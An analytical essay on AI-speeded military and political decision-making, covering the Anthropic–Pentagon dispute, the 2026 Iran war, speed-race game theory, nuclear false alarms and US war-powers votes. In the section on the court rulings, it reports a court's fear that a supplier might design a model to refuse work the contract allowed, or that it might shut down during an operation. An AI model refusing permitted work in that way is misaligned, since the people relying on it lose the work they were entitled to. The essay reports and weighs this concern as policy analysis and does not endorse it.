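Anthropic says the limits concern broad kinds of use and give it no say in particular operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved, and that the law hasn't caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. As far as the company knew, neither limit had slowed the armed forces' use of its models. After the break, he repeated in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions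 belong to the military.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The military was still using Claude when the Iran campaign began the next day.

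Two federal courts have since disagreed about the designation, which rested on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found it undisputed that the company can't access, change or switch off a model once the military has deployed it, and noted that the Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

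On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also rejected the claim of retaliation and worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Even if a supplier can't change the version already in use, it could in principle shape a new one during training, though the Pentagon could catch this in testing.

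On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

Whether the two limits count as protection or obstruction depends on who should make such decisions, and counting delays can't settle that. The limits had little to do with the speed of strategic decisions, because Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for the intelligence analysis and operational planning that would inform a choice about war. Replacing the model took longer than banning it. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Huamani's report suggests that the removal was still going on in late September, more than three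 weeks after the deadline. The lawsuits may have caused some of the delay.

### Which friction goes first

The Pentagon's record suggests that the order in which friction disappears depends mainly on who can remove it.

| Source of delay | What removing it takes | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own rules on testing, contracts and security approval | A waiver | Hegseth created a board with power to waive them in January |
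| Reliance on one AI company on the most secret networks | Approval of more companies | One became eight by 1 May |
| Lack of standard methods for testing AI | Specialists, money and trials | Trump ordered them in June, for early October |
| Gaps in training | A curriculum and time to teach it | Trump ordered a curriculum in June, for early October |
| Requirements in law | A vote in Congress | The board has no power over these |

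A government in a hurry may remove protective steps before it removes waste, even if it would rather cut the waste first. Many protective steps, such as tests and second signatures, exist only as rules, which an official can waive in an afternoon. Much of the worst waste is built into equipment and habits, which are harder to change. Making old databases compatible takes engineers and money, and teaching officers to use AI well takes them away from other work.

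Some of the time saved this way may be lost later. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. A rushed test could save three weeks but leave the software unused within months. To find out whether the savings last, the Pentagon could publish how long an operations order takes from first draft to signature, with and without AI, and how often reviewers change the draft.

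At the strategic level, most of the remaining delay comes from consulting people who have a say in the decision. Ministers, allied governments and, in some countries, a legislature have to consider a war before it begins, and no procurement board can waive their role. A leader can sometimes bypass them, though. This requires no new software or training, and it becomes more tempting as consultation takes up a larger share of the total time.

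## When deciding faster gives an advantage

The fourth premise is that faster decisions give an advantage that rivals must match. If it is false, a democracy can take a week over a decision that its rival makes in an hour and lose nothing. Speed helps against missiles and cyberattacks, but much less when one government is trying to make another give in. So the pressure on states to match each other's speed depends on how much they gain from it and how much they think they gain.

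### The claim that the faster side wins

Boyd, a former fighter pilot, thought that an opponent who responds too slowly ends up responding to a situation that has already changed. Suppose one commander needs two hours to observe, orient, decide and act, and the other needs six. By the time the slower commander acts on what he saw at noon, the faster one has moved three times, and the slower one's order no longer fits the battlefield. If this continues, his orders make less and less sense to the units that receive them.

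Armed forces call this goal "decision advantage", which means deciding better or sooner than an opponent, so that the opponent is always responding. The US Air Force named its Nellis trials after the term. *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI turns "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, claimed that cutting a kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

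Lacey (2026) makes the boldest version of the claim in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicting that in wars after 2030, any military that insists on keeping people in the loop "will lose". His forecast assumes artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people) and mainly concerns the decisive early battles. So even Lacey's argument is about how to fight a war, not whether to start one. A cabinet could spend weeks deciding whether to fight and then leave the fighting to machines, unless the enemy attacked first.

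Before the Iran war, Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* argued that there was little proof that AI wins wars. It also disputed the idea that only AI can defeat AI, because an enemy can jam or destroy the networks that carry the data. Russia's most effective defence against Ukrainian drones at the time was radio jamming, not drones of its own. The article's claim that armed forces had barely adopted AI for fighting is now out of date, but its point about networks still holds, because processing data faster doesn't help a headquarters that can't receive any.

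Boyd's argument works best when the slower side's information goes out of date quickly, and when the faster side can act as soon as it decides and win without its opponent's consent. These conditions hold in a dogfight between two aircraft, but mostly not in a blockade, where ships take weeks to arrive and success depends on the other government's consent.

### Where speed helps and where it doesn't

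When Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in 2025, the 44 American soldiers there had about two minutes to respond, as Neda Bolourchi writes for the Modern War Institute. They had no time for discussion, so someone had to settle the rules for responding beforehand. A cyberattack that spreads through a network in seconds allows even less time. In such cases, even a correct decision is useless if it comes too late, and a faster system can stop an attack that would otherwise succeed.

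Deciding too fast for the other side to respond can undermine coercion, which means using threats or pain to change another government's behaviour. That government's leaders need time to understand the demand, argue about it and find a way to yield without losing power. If they need ten days to agree on a concession, and an AI system recommends a new escalation every 12 hours, the faster side could escalate 20 times before the first threat had a chance to work. The slower government would then be answering a demand that no longer stood. That confusion would help the faster side in a battle, but a government using coercion needs the other side to answer its current demand.

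Seven weeks passed between the British cabinet's approval of the Falklands task force and the main landing, which gave Argentina time to withdraw and American mediators time to seek a settlement. Argentina stayed, so time doesn't guarantee that coercion will work. But if British troops had landed on the first day, there would have been no chance of a settlement.

Occupation is slow for a similar reason. An army can capture a city in days, but the inhabitants decide whether to cooperate after months of seeing how the occupier behaves and whether it looks likely to stay. AI could help a commander send patrols to the right streets sooner, but it can't shorten the months the inhabitants need to judge the occupier.

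Faster decisions can also drive away a country's allies. In NATO operations, a national commander can use a "red card" to refuse to take part in a strike that breaks his country's rules. RUSI points out that this requires a moment at which he can see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. If software cuts that moment to seconds, the alliance must either wait for him or strike without his consent, and a government that can't refuse a particular strike may decide not to join the war.

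### The political results of the Iran campaign

The Iran campaign is a good test of whether speed wins wars, because US forces could find and strike targets far faster than Iran could. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper described the opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. The Arms Control Association reports that US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control sites. The opening American and Israeli strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which severely disrupted Iran's decision-making.

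President Trump promised in March to force Iran's "unconditional surrender". According to Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026), by 10 November the Iranian regime had survived, and commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, was still about 65 per cent below its prewar level. Central Command estimated the war's cost at $47.1 billion by mid-October, excluding repairs to its bases. Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress, which Vice President Vance blamed on the war.

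The two governments signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in late November that talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes. On 4 December, Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The conditions include an end to US sanctions and the American blockade, the withdrawal of US forces from the region, and compensation.

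Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco argue in *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that the United States won a "war of destruction" but lost a "war of disruption". Iran used cheap drones and missiles to make the strait too dangerous for ordinary shipping. Bolourchi reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first strikes, and that within 24 hours ship traffic through the strait had fallen 81 per cent from its 22 February level. Shipowners, insurers and crews had decided to stay away, and destroying another Iranian headquarters would not have changed that decision.

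The United States then blockaded Iran's ports, and the war came to depend on which side could hold out longer. A side that expects to outlast its opponent has little reason to hurry. According to Bremer and Grieco, intelligence assessments concluded that Iran could endure the blockade for at least 90 to 120 days, while rising fuel prices put pressure on American voters and allied governments. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes Iran as trying to raise its opponents' costs gradually over a long confrontation.

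That doesn't mean Iran has won. Its economy is suffering, the war has badly damaged its armed forces, and the United States has met none of Iran's demands in full. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf. Fast targeting may also have prevented Iran from launching more missiles at its neighbours. The disappointing results probably had less to do with fast targeting than with ambitious aims and the lack of a serious plan for the strait, which Bremer and Grieco consider the deeper problem.

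The campaign is therefore better evidence about fast targeting than about fast strategic decisions. It shows that thousands of quick tactical decisions can't make up for a weak strategy, but it doesn't show what would have happened if AI had helped leaders choose a better one. US planners had worked on the target set for months or years, which was enough time to consider what Iran might do to shipping.

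Attacking an opponent's ability to decide can also make a war harder to end, because a state that wants surrender needs somebody on the other side with the authority to order it. Iran had to choose a new supreme leader before anyone could accept terms in his name, though nobody outside Iran's government knows whether this delayed a settlement. Bolourchi recommends that a team start planning for the end of a war on its first day, because a settlement may have to cover sanctions, shipping, nuclear enrichment and allied militias. Faster planning could help the team prepare for those issues.

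### The pressure to match a rival

A simple game shows why states might speed up even if both would prefer not to. Two rivals each choose whether to deliberate or accelerate. The first number in each cell is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival deliberates | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State deliberates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State accelerates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

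If the rival deliberates, the state gets 3 by deliberating and 4 by accelerating. If the rival accelerates, the state gets 1 by deliberating and 2 by accelerating. Accelerating is better either way, and the same is true for the rival. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore accelerate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both deliberated.

Now suppose speed gives a smaller advantage, so a state that accelerates alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. If its rival deliberates, the state does better by deliberating too, because it gets 3 rather than 2.5. Mutual deliberation is therefore stable, since neither state gains by accelerating alone.

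But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a state whose rival accelerates still gets 2 by accelerating and only 1 by deliberating. Each state's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If it thinks its rival will deliberate with probability *q*, its average payoff is 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) from deliberating and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from accelerating. Deliberating is better only if *q* is more than two-thirds. So a smaller advantage from speed makes restraint possible, but each side still needs to be fairly confident that the other will deliberate.

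A state that is harder to hurt has less need to trust its rival. If better defences raised the payoff for deliberating against a faster rival from 1 to 2.2, deliberating would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Spending on forces that can survive a surprise attack may therefore protect a state's ability to deliberate better than spending on faster planning software.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the fourth premise depends on the payoff for accelerating alone. Missile defence probably resembles the first version of the game, in which a state that accelerates alone gets 4. Judging by Iran, coercion looks more like the second version. But if a rival wrongly believes that accelerating alone is worth 4, it will accelerate, and a state that knows better will still have to choose between payoffs of 2 and 1.

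The game also leaves out some ways of escaping the dilemma. Real governments face each other repeatedly, so one may hold back now to encourage the other to hold back later. They can also speed up intelligence analysis while leaving ministers as much time to argue as before.

### The fear of surprise attack

The pressure to act quickly is most dangerous when the decision is whether to strike first. A crisis is stable if neither side would gain by striking first. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that both want peace can still end up fighting. He imagined a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both may want the burglar just to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

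New technology can increase this fear by making a first strike more effective. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state loses nothing if peace holds, 60 if it strikes first and 100 if its rival does. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the chance that the rival attacks, so striking first looks better once that chance passes 60 per cent. If the technology cuts the loss from striking first to 30, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. Leaders on each side also know that the other side's threshold has fallen, which gives them another reason to expect an attack.

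AI could make a crisis less stable by helping states find each other's hidden weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites earlier research on whether AI could track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Erskine and Miller warn that AI could influence decisions about nuclear use by changing the nuclear balance, even if no leader consults it. But AI could also make a crisis more stable if it detected preparations for an attack early enough for the defender to disperse its forces. A surprise attack would then achieve less, so both sides would have less reason to launch one.

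### What a nuclear alarm means

The argument for leaders taking their time is weakest when they are warned of a nuclear attack. A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Detecting the missiles, assessing the warning and sending orders to launch crews would use up much of that time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

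Most of this pressure to decide quickly comes from wanting to launch land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them. A president who was willing to lose those missiles and retaliate from submarines could wait to see whether any warheads landed.

Both sides have had false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live computer system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles and dismissed the alarm within minutes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a computer error and did not pass it on as a real warning.

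Arithmetic favours this kind of scepticism. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any one occasion is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when there is no attack. In ten million occasions there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means a real attack is therefore:

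99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1 per cent

Because real attacks are so rare, about 99 out of 100 alarms from a system that sounds extremely accurate would be false. Even if AI made false alarms 100 times rarer, about half of all alarms would still be false.

A second sensor can help more. If a radar with the same error rates also reports an attack, and the two systems fail independently, the chance of a real attack rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. If the radar detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. Radars usually detect a missile later in its flight than satellites do, so waiting a few minutes could help more than any increase in the speed of analysis. But the two systems have to be independent. In 1979 the error was in the computers behind the displays, so officers had to check the sensors directly.

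How believable an alarm is also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a severe crisis put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, a single alarm from the same system would raise their estimate to about 91 per cent. An AI system that exaggerated an enemy's hostility could therefore make a false alarm far more dangerous, even if the AI had no connection to the warning sensors.

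According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN in the 1980s to assess the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions. Its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

The New Republic describes the growing use of AI in systems meant to predict missile launches, an approach called "left of launch", and the fear that this will encourage pre-emptive strikes. A prediction gives leaders more time than radar, which can establish only whether a missile is already in the air. But a prediction is harder to confirm, because no sensor can show that a government was about to launch a missile.

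### Acting sooner or thinking longer

Leaders can use the time AI saves to act sooner or to think longer. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning, and officers need six minutes to assess it. If AI cuts the assessment to two minutes, the president has eight minutes to decide instead of four. But the armed forces could instead set the deadline four minutes earlier so that the missiles launch sooner. The president would then still have only four minutes to decide, and any evidence that arrived in the four minutes after the new deadline would come too late.

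Whether leaders should act sooner or use the saved time to think should depend on how much harm a delay could do and what they could learn during it. A crew that waits when a missile is about to hit its ship will lose the ship and learn little. But when a satellite detects an apparent attack that radar has not yet confirmed, waiting may prevent a nuclear war. A state whose forces can survive an attack risks less by waiting, so it can spend more of the saved time thinking.

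Habits and performance targets also influence the choice. A headquarters that measures its success by the number of strikes per day will tend to use faster software to order more strikes. A government can protect time for thought with the fixed delays that Oxford Political Review proposes, or by requiring a second source before anyone acts on a warning. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a declaration in which a group of Nobel laureates calls on nuclear-armed states to lengthen their decision times and involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force.

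More time is useful only if leaders can use it to question what they are told. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that software may give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out more creative solutions. A leader might gain more from two minutes on the telephone to the other side than from eight minutes choosing between three kinds of attack.

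Leaders can also do much of their thinking before a crisis begins. *The Hour That Worked* cites Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on two sites in about 25 minutes, but planners had spent years working out which weapons to use against which targets. The commentary contrasts this with the 2026 campaign, where it says faster targeting left no time for anyone to catch the error that led to the strike on the school at Minab.

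The contrast is less clear than this, because planners had also prepared much of the 2026 campaign in advance, and the military reportedly ignored warnings about its old data. The commentary acknowledges that a few bunkers are much easier to study than thousands of targets. Still, it sensibly proposes that, whatever the pace, someone should confirm at a fixed point that the data are current.

Preparation works only for situations that somebody has foreseen. Planners could choose the bombs for a known bunker years ahead, but they couldn't decide in advance what to offer a new Iranian leader after his predecessor's death. Leaders would have to think about that during the war, and AI could give them more time to do it.

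### Threats that remove the decision

A government might also gain an advantage by giving up a decision. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a computer would have the same effect.

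They ran three experiments in Britain between September 2023 and October 2024. The first two surveyed about 800 and 1,060 members of the public, and the third surveyed 117 members of parliament. All three used the same basic scenario:

1. In 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without explicitly mentioning a nuclear response.
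2. Participants estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and say whether Britain should do so anyway.
3. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon. In one form of the threat, people keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if sensors detected NATO's attack.
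4. They answer the questions again. Members of the public saw only one form of the explicit threat, while the MPs saw both in random order.

In the first experiment, the public thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely when the threat was automated, and 20 per cent strongly opposed ignoring the warning, compared with 11 per cent when it was not automated. A sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision may have encouraged these responses, and Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from the second experiment. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

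MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent for both threats, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when they could not reason with the decision-maker, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to use as an excuse for backing down. The sample was only 117 MPs and the effect was small, so the result is suggestive at most.

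The scenario also made the threat more credible than a real one would be, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a government would struggle to prove that its system was on and might bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against building such a system.

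The advantage of automating nuclear forces comes from losing the ability to back down, not from deciding quickly. But faster conventional decisions could still create pressure to automate nuclear ones, even if no country wanted that at first. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that if AI makes conventional war faster, a country may fear losing its leaders or its army before it can respond, and automate its nuclear forces as insurance.

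The Soviet "dead hand" system shows that partial automation can also give leaders more time. It used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, then checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. A leader who trusted the system could wait to see whether a doubtful alarm was real, because retaliation would follow even if he died. But relying on the system carried the risk that the sensors or the communications check would fail, or that the officer would make the wrong choice.

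### Automated defences that set each other off

Two automated defences can start a fight even if both follow cautious rules. Suppose each is programmed to answer an attack with equal force but overestimates the force of the attack by 20 per cent. Each response is then stronger than the last, and the tenth is about six times as strong as the original attack. This takes less than two minutes if each response takes ten seconds, whereas responses that take an hour each would give leaders ten hours to notice the pattern and call each other.

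Schwartz and Horowitz compare this danger with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped erase roughly a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. The market recovered, but deaths in a war are irreversible. American regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. No regulator can pause a war between two states, so each state would have to build limits into its own system or agree on them with its rival.

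One such limit is to automate interception but not retaliation. Shooting down an incoming missile kills nobody on the attacker's territory and gives the attacker's automated system no strike to respond to. Bombing the launcher can kill people there and trigger a response, so a person should approve it, even though some launchers will move before approval arrives. A state could also cap the number of automatic responses. Once the system reached the cap, it could only defend until an officer renewed its authority. An enemy who knew the cap might try to use it up with cheap drones, so interceptions could not count toward it.

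## What democratic deliberation does and how fast it can be

The fifth premise is that deliberation cannot speed up as much as analysis and planning without losing its purpose. Whether this is true depends on who is deliberating. A president's advisers can meet within an hour and a legislature can vote within days, but voters may wait years for an election. Each group also contributes something different to a decision about war, and shorter decision times threaten some contributions much more than others.

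### Advisers, legislators and the public

Advisers mainly supply information and correct errors. An intelligence chief might tell the cabinet that a rival has two submarines in port, and the head of the navy might reply that this makes a blockade too dangerous. That exchange takes minutes if both are in the room. It takes longer when someone has to find out something new or abandon a view they have already defended. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy's committee deliberated for six days before he announced a decision.

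Legislators give or refuse consent on behalf of the people who will pay for a war and fight in it. Some legislators also belong to rival parties and gain by finding faults, so they can catch errors that a leader's advisers share. The public adds facts that officials may not have. A shipping insurer, for example, might know better than a general when tankers would stop using a strait. Voters can also remove a leader whose war goes badly.

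Public deliberation may also make a government's threats and promises more believable. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that rivals have more reason to believe a public threat because leaders who back down from one lose support at home. The evidence is mixed. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in 2011 that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit themselves, and that voters care more about the policy than about whether leaders follow through on their threats. A government can't get any such benefit from a decision it makes in secret.

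| Contribution | Who mainly provides it | What needs elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Advisers and outside experts | Waiting for new reports, and for outsiders to respond |
| Correction of errors | Advisers and opposition legislators | Checking disputed facts and changing minds |
| Consent | Legislators | Very little, once they understand the question |
| Accountability | Voters and legislators | Seeing the results, then waiting for an election |
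| Believable commitments | Legislators and the public | Letting other states see that support lasts |

AI can cut the time people spend reading and preparing, but it can't make a witness come forward sooner. A fast crisis therefore does the most damage to error correction, which is of little use after the decision. It does less damage to consent, which takes the least time, and to accountability, which can come after the decision as long as somebody records what leaders knew.

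### How quickly legislatures have voted

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. President Roosevelt asked Congress to declare war at 12.30 the next afternoon, both chambers voted within about an hour of his speech, and he signed the declaration at 4.10, roughly 27 hours after the attack began. Other legislatures have also voted within days.

| Vote | Counted from | Time to vote |
|---|---|---|
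| US declaration of war on Japan, 1941 | Attack on Pearl Harbor | 1 day |
| US Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, 1964 | Reported attack on US destroyers | 3 days |
| US authorisation of force, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | 3 days |
| German troops for Afghanistan, December 2001 | Cabinet request | 1 day |
| British vote on striking Syria, 2013 | Chemical attack near Damascus | 8 days |
| German forces against Islamic State, 2015 | Cabinet request | 3 days |

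The 1964 vote shows that a legislature can miss a factual error when it hurries. Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution three days after North Vietnamese boats reportedly attacked two American destroyers on 4 August. The attack almost certainly never happened, but only two senators voted against the resolution, and President Johnson relied on it as he sent hundreds of thousands of troops to Vietnam.

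Congress used its three days better in 2001. The White House first asked for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Legislators narrowed this to force against those responsible for the attacks and those who harboured them. The British House of Commons went further in 2013 and refused, by 285 votes to 272, to support strikes on Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result, although no law obliged him to.

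Germany has a stricter rule. Its Constitutional Court decided in 1994 that the government needs the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, before it sends armed forces into a military operation abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government submits a mandate stating the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops and the duration. The Bundestag can accept or reject the mandate but not amend it. For minor deployments, consent is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of members demand a debate within seven days. In an emergency the government can act first, but it must then seek consent without delay and withdraw the troops if the Bundestag refuses.

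The emergency rule can leave parliament with little to decide. German forces began evacuating people from Kabul on 16 August 2021, the Bundestag approved the mission on 25 August, and the last German evacuation flight left the next day. But Germany could hardly have waited for a debate while the Taliban were taking the city. The procedure still made the government explain the operation and recorded how each member voted.

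### The 60-day limit in American law

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often started military operations without asking. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973 to regain some control. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, explains how its time limits work:

1. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
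2. He must stop using those forces within 60 days of the report, or of the date it was due, unless Congress has authorised the operation.
3. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops' safety requires it while he withdraws them.

According to the text on the US government's govinfo site, Congress can also extend the 60 days by law, and the limit does not apply if an armed attack leaves Congress physically unable to meet. The drafters expected legislators to move quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* describes a procedure that requires members to vote on a bill within three days of its reaching the second chamber's floor.

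Presidents have tended to treat the 60 days as permission to fight without Congress's approval. Corn and Finkelstein (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury Puts Congress and the Constitution to the Test*, argue that the law gives no such permission. They see the 60 days as a grace period in which a president can try to persuade Congress, and they argue that he has no authority to start a war without its express consent except in an emergency caused by an attack.

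Congress also lost its easiest way to stop a war. The 1973 law let both chambers order a withdrawal by simple majority, through a concurrent resolution that never goes to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in another law, and most lawyers now consider the war powers version unconstitutional. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* notes that Congress therefore needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto and end a war, even though starting that war should have required majority approval.

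The remaining safeguard, the 60-day limit, depends on the word "hostilities", which the law doesn't define. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya no longer counted as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. In November 2025 an official in the Trump administration made a similar argument about strikes on suspected drug boats, because the strikes were mostly carried out by drones launched from far away. If that reasoning stands, a president could fight a long war with autonomous weapons without ever triggering the 60-day limit. This loophole could weaken Congress more than any increase in planning speed.

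A limit measured in days also permits more destruction as targeting gets faster. CSIS's comparison implies a pace of 100 targets a day before Maven, at which US forces would strike 6,000 targets in 60 days. At the average pace of the first 38 days in Iran, they would strike about 20,500. The supply of aircraft and munitions would limit the real total, but the legislators who chose 60 days in 1973 were not thinking of campaigns at that pace.

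### What Congress did about the Iran campaign

Congress had warning of the 2026 war. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and Israeli Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) notes that the United States sent extra aircraft and ships to the Middle East in preparation while it was holding talks with Iran. Members of both chambers had drafted resolutions to restrain President Trump long before the strikes (Fortune, 2026), and two representatives had planned a House vote for the following week.

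Nobody asked Congress to authorise the war with Iran before the attack on Saturday 28 February 2026. That Tuesday, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spent an hour briefing the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of their intelligence committees. He phoned them again shortly before the attack and reached seven, according to Gringlas (2026), in *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers*. The armed services committees heard only after the bombing had begun.

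The votes came after the war had started. The table combines information from IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026), Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026), Jalonick, Mascaro and Groves's *House narrowly rejects resolution to halt Trump’s war on Iran* (2026), and the article by Corn and Finkelstein.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Resolution to end the war |
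|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | Rejected |
| 5 March | House | Rejected, 212–219 |
| Early June | House | Adopted, 215–208 |
| 23 June | Senate | Adopted, 50–48 |
| 15 September | House | Adopted, 220–204 |
| 24 September | Senate | Rejected, 49–50 |
| 19 November | Senate | Rejected, 48–51 |

These are only some of the votes. The November vote was the Senate's 15th on ending the war, and a House attempt in the spring failed 213 to 214, according to the Associated Press' *House rejects effort to withdraw US forces from the Iran war*.

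Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* that, with the June vote, both chambers had told the president to withdraw US forces from the war. They had done the same twice in Trump's first term, over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Those were joint resolutions, which a president can veto, and Trump vetoed both. The June measure, passed 115 days after the war began and during a ceasefire, was a concurrent resolution, which most people regard as non-binding. If it had been a joint resolution and Trump had vetoed it, opponents of the war would have needed 16 more votes in the Senate and 67 more in the House to override the veto with the same turnout.

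The 60-day limit expired on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. Just Security disputes this, because the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports and had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April. In July Trump notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on the 7th, two weeks after the Senate's vote. This notice opened a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). That window closed in September, but the two sides were still exchanging strikes in late November.

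Congress had time to act before the war, so the speed of AI does not explain why it was left out. More than three days passed between Rubio's briefing and the first strike, and in 1941 Congress declared war in one. The administration bypassed Congress, and most Republicans let it. NOTUS's *Rapid U.S. Military Operation in Iran Hasn’t Sparked Quick Response by Congress* reports that two days into the war, Rubio said it was impossible to notify 535 people, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that telling Congress could have compromised security. Neither argument depends on how fast AI can plan. Congress didn't hurry either. The House was not due back until the fifth day of the war and planned to leave again on the sixth. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who had been at the briefing, said Congress was irrelevant "because we've not used our power".

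Secrecy was a serious concern because a public debate about an attack on 28 February might have sent Iran's leaders into hiding. But Congress can authorise force without naming a day, as it did for Iraq in October 2002, five months before the invasion. The administration also said the threat from Iran was imminent. However, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, noted at a meeting summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* that officials had declined to substantiate this claim.

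Faster targeting may still have reduced what the votes could achieve. Judging by CENTCOM's totals, US forces had struck more than 2,000 targets by the time the Senate first voted on 4 March. Corn and Finkelstein argue that Congress finds it harder to end a war than to prevent one, and a president who can destroy more before the first vote leaves legislators less to prevent.

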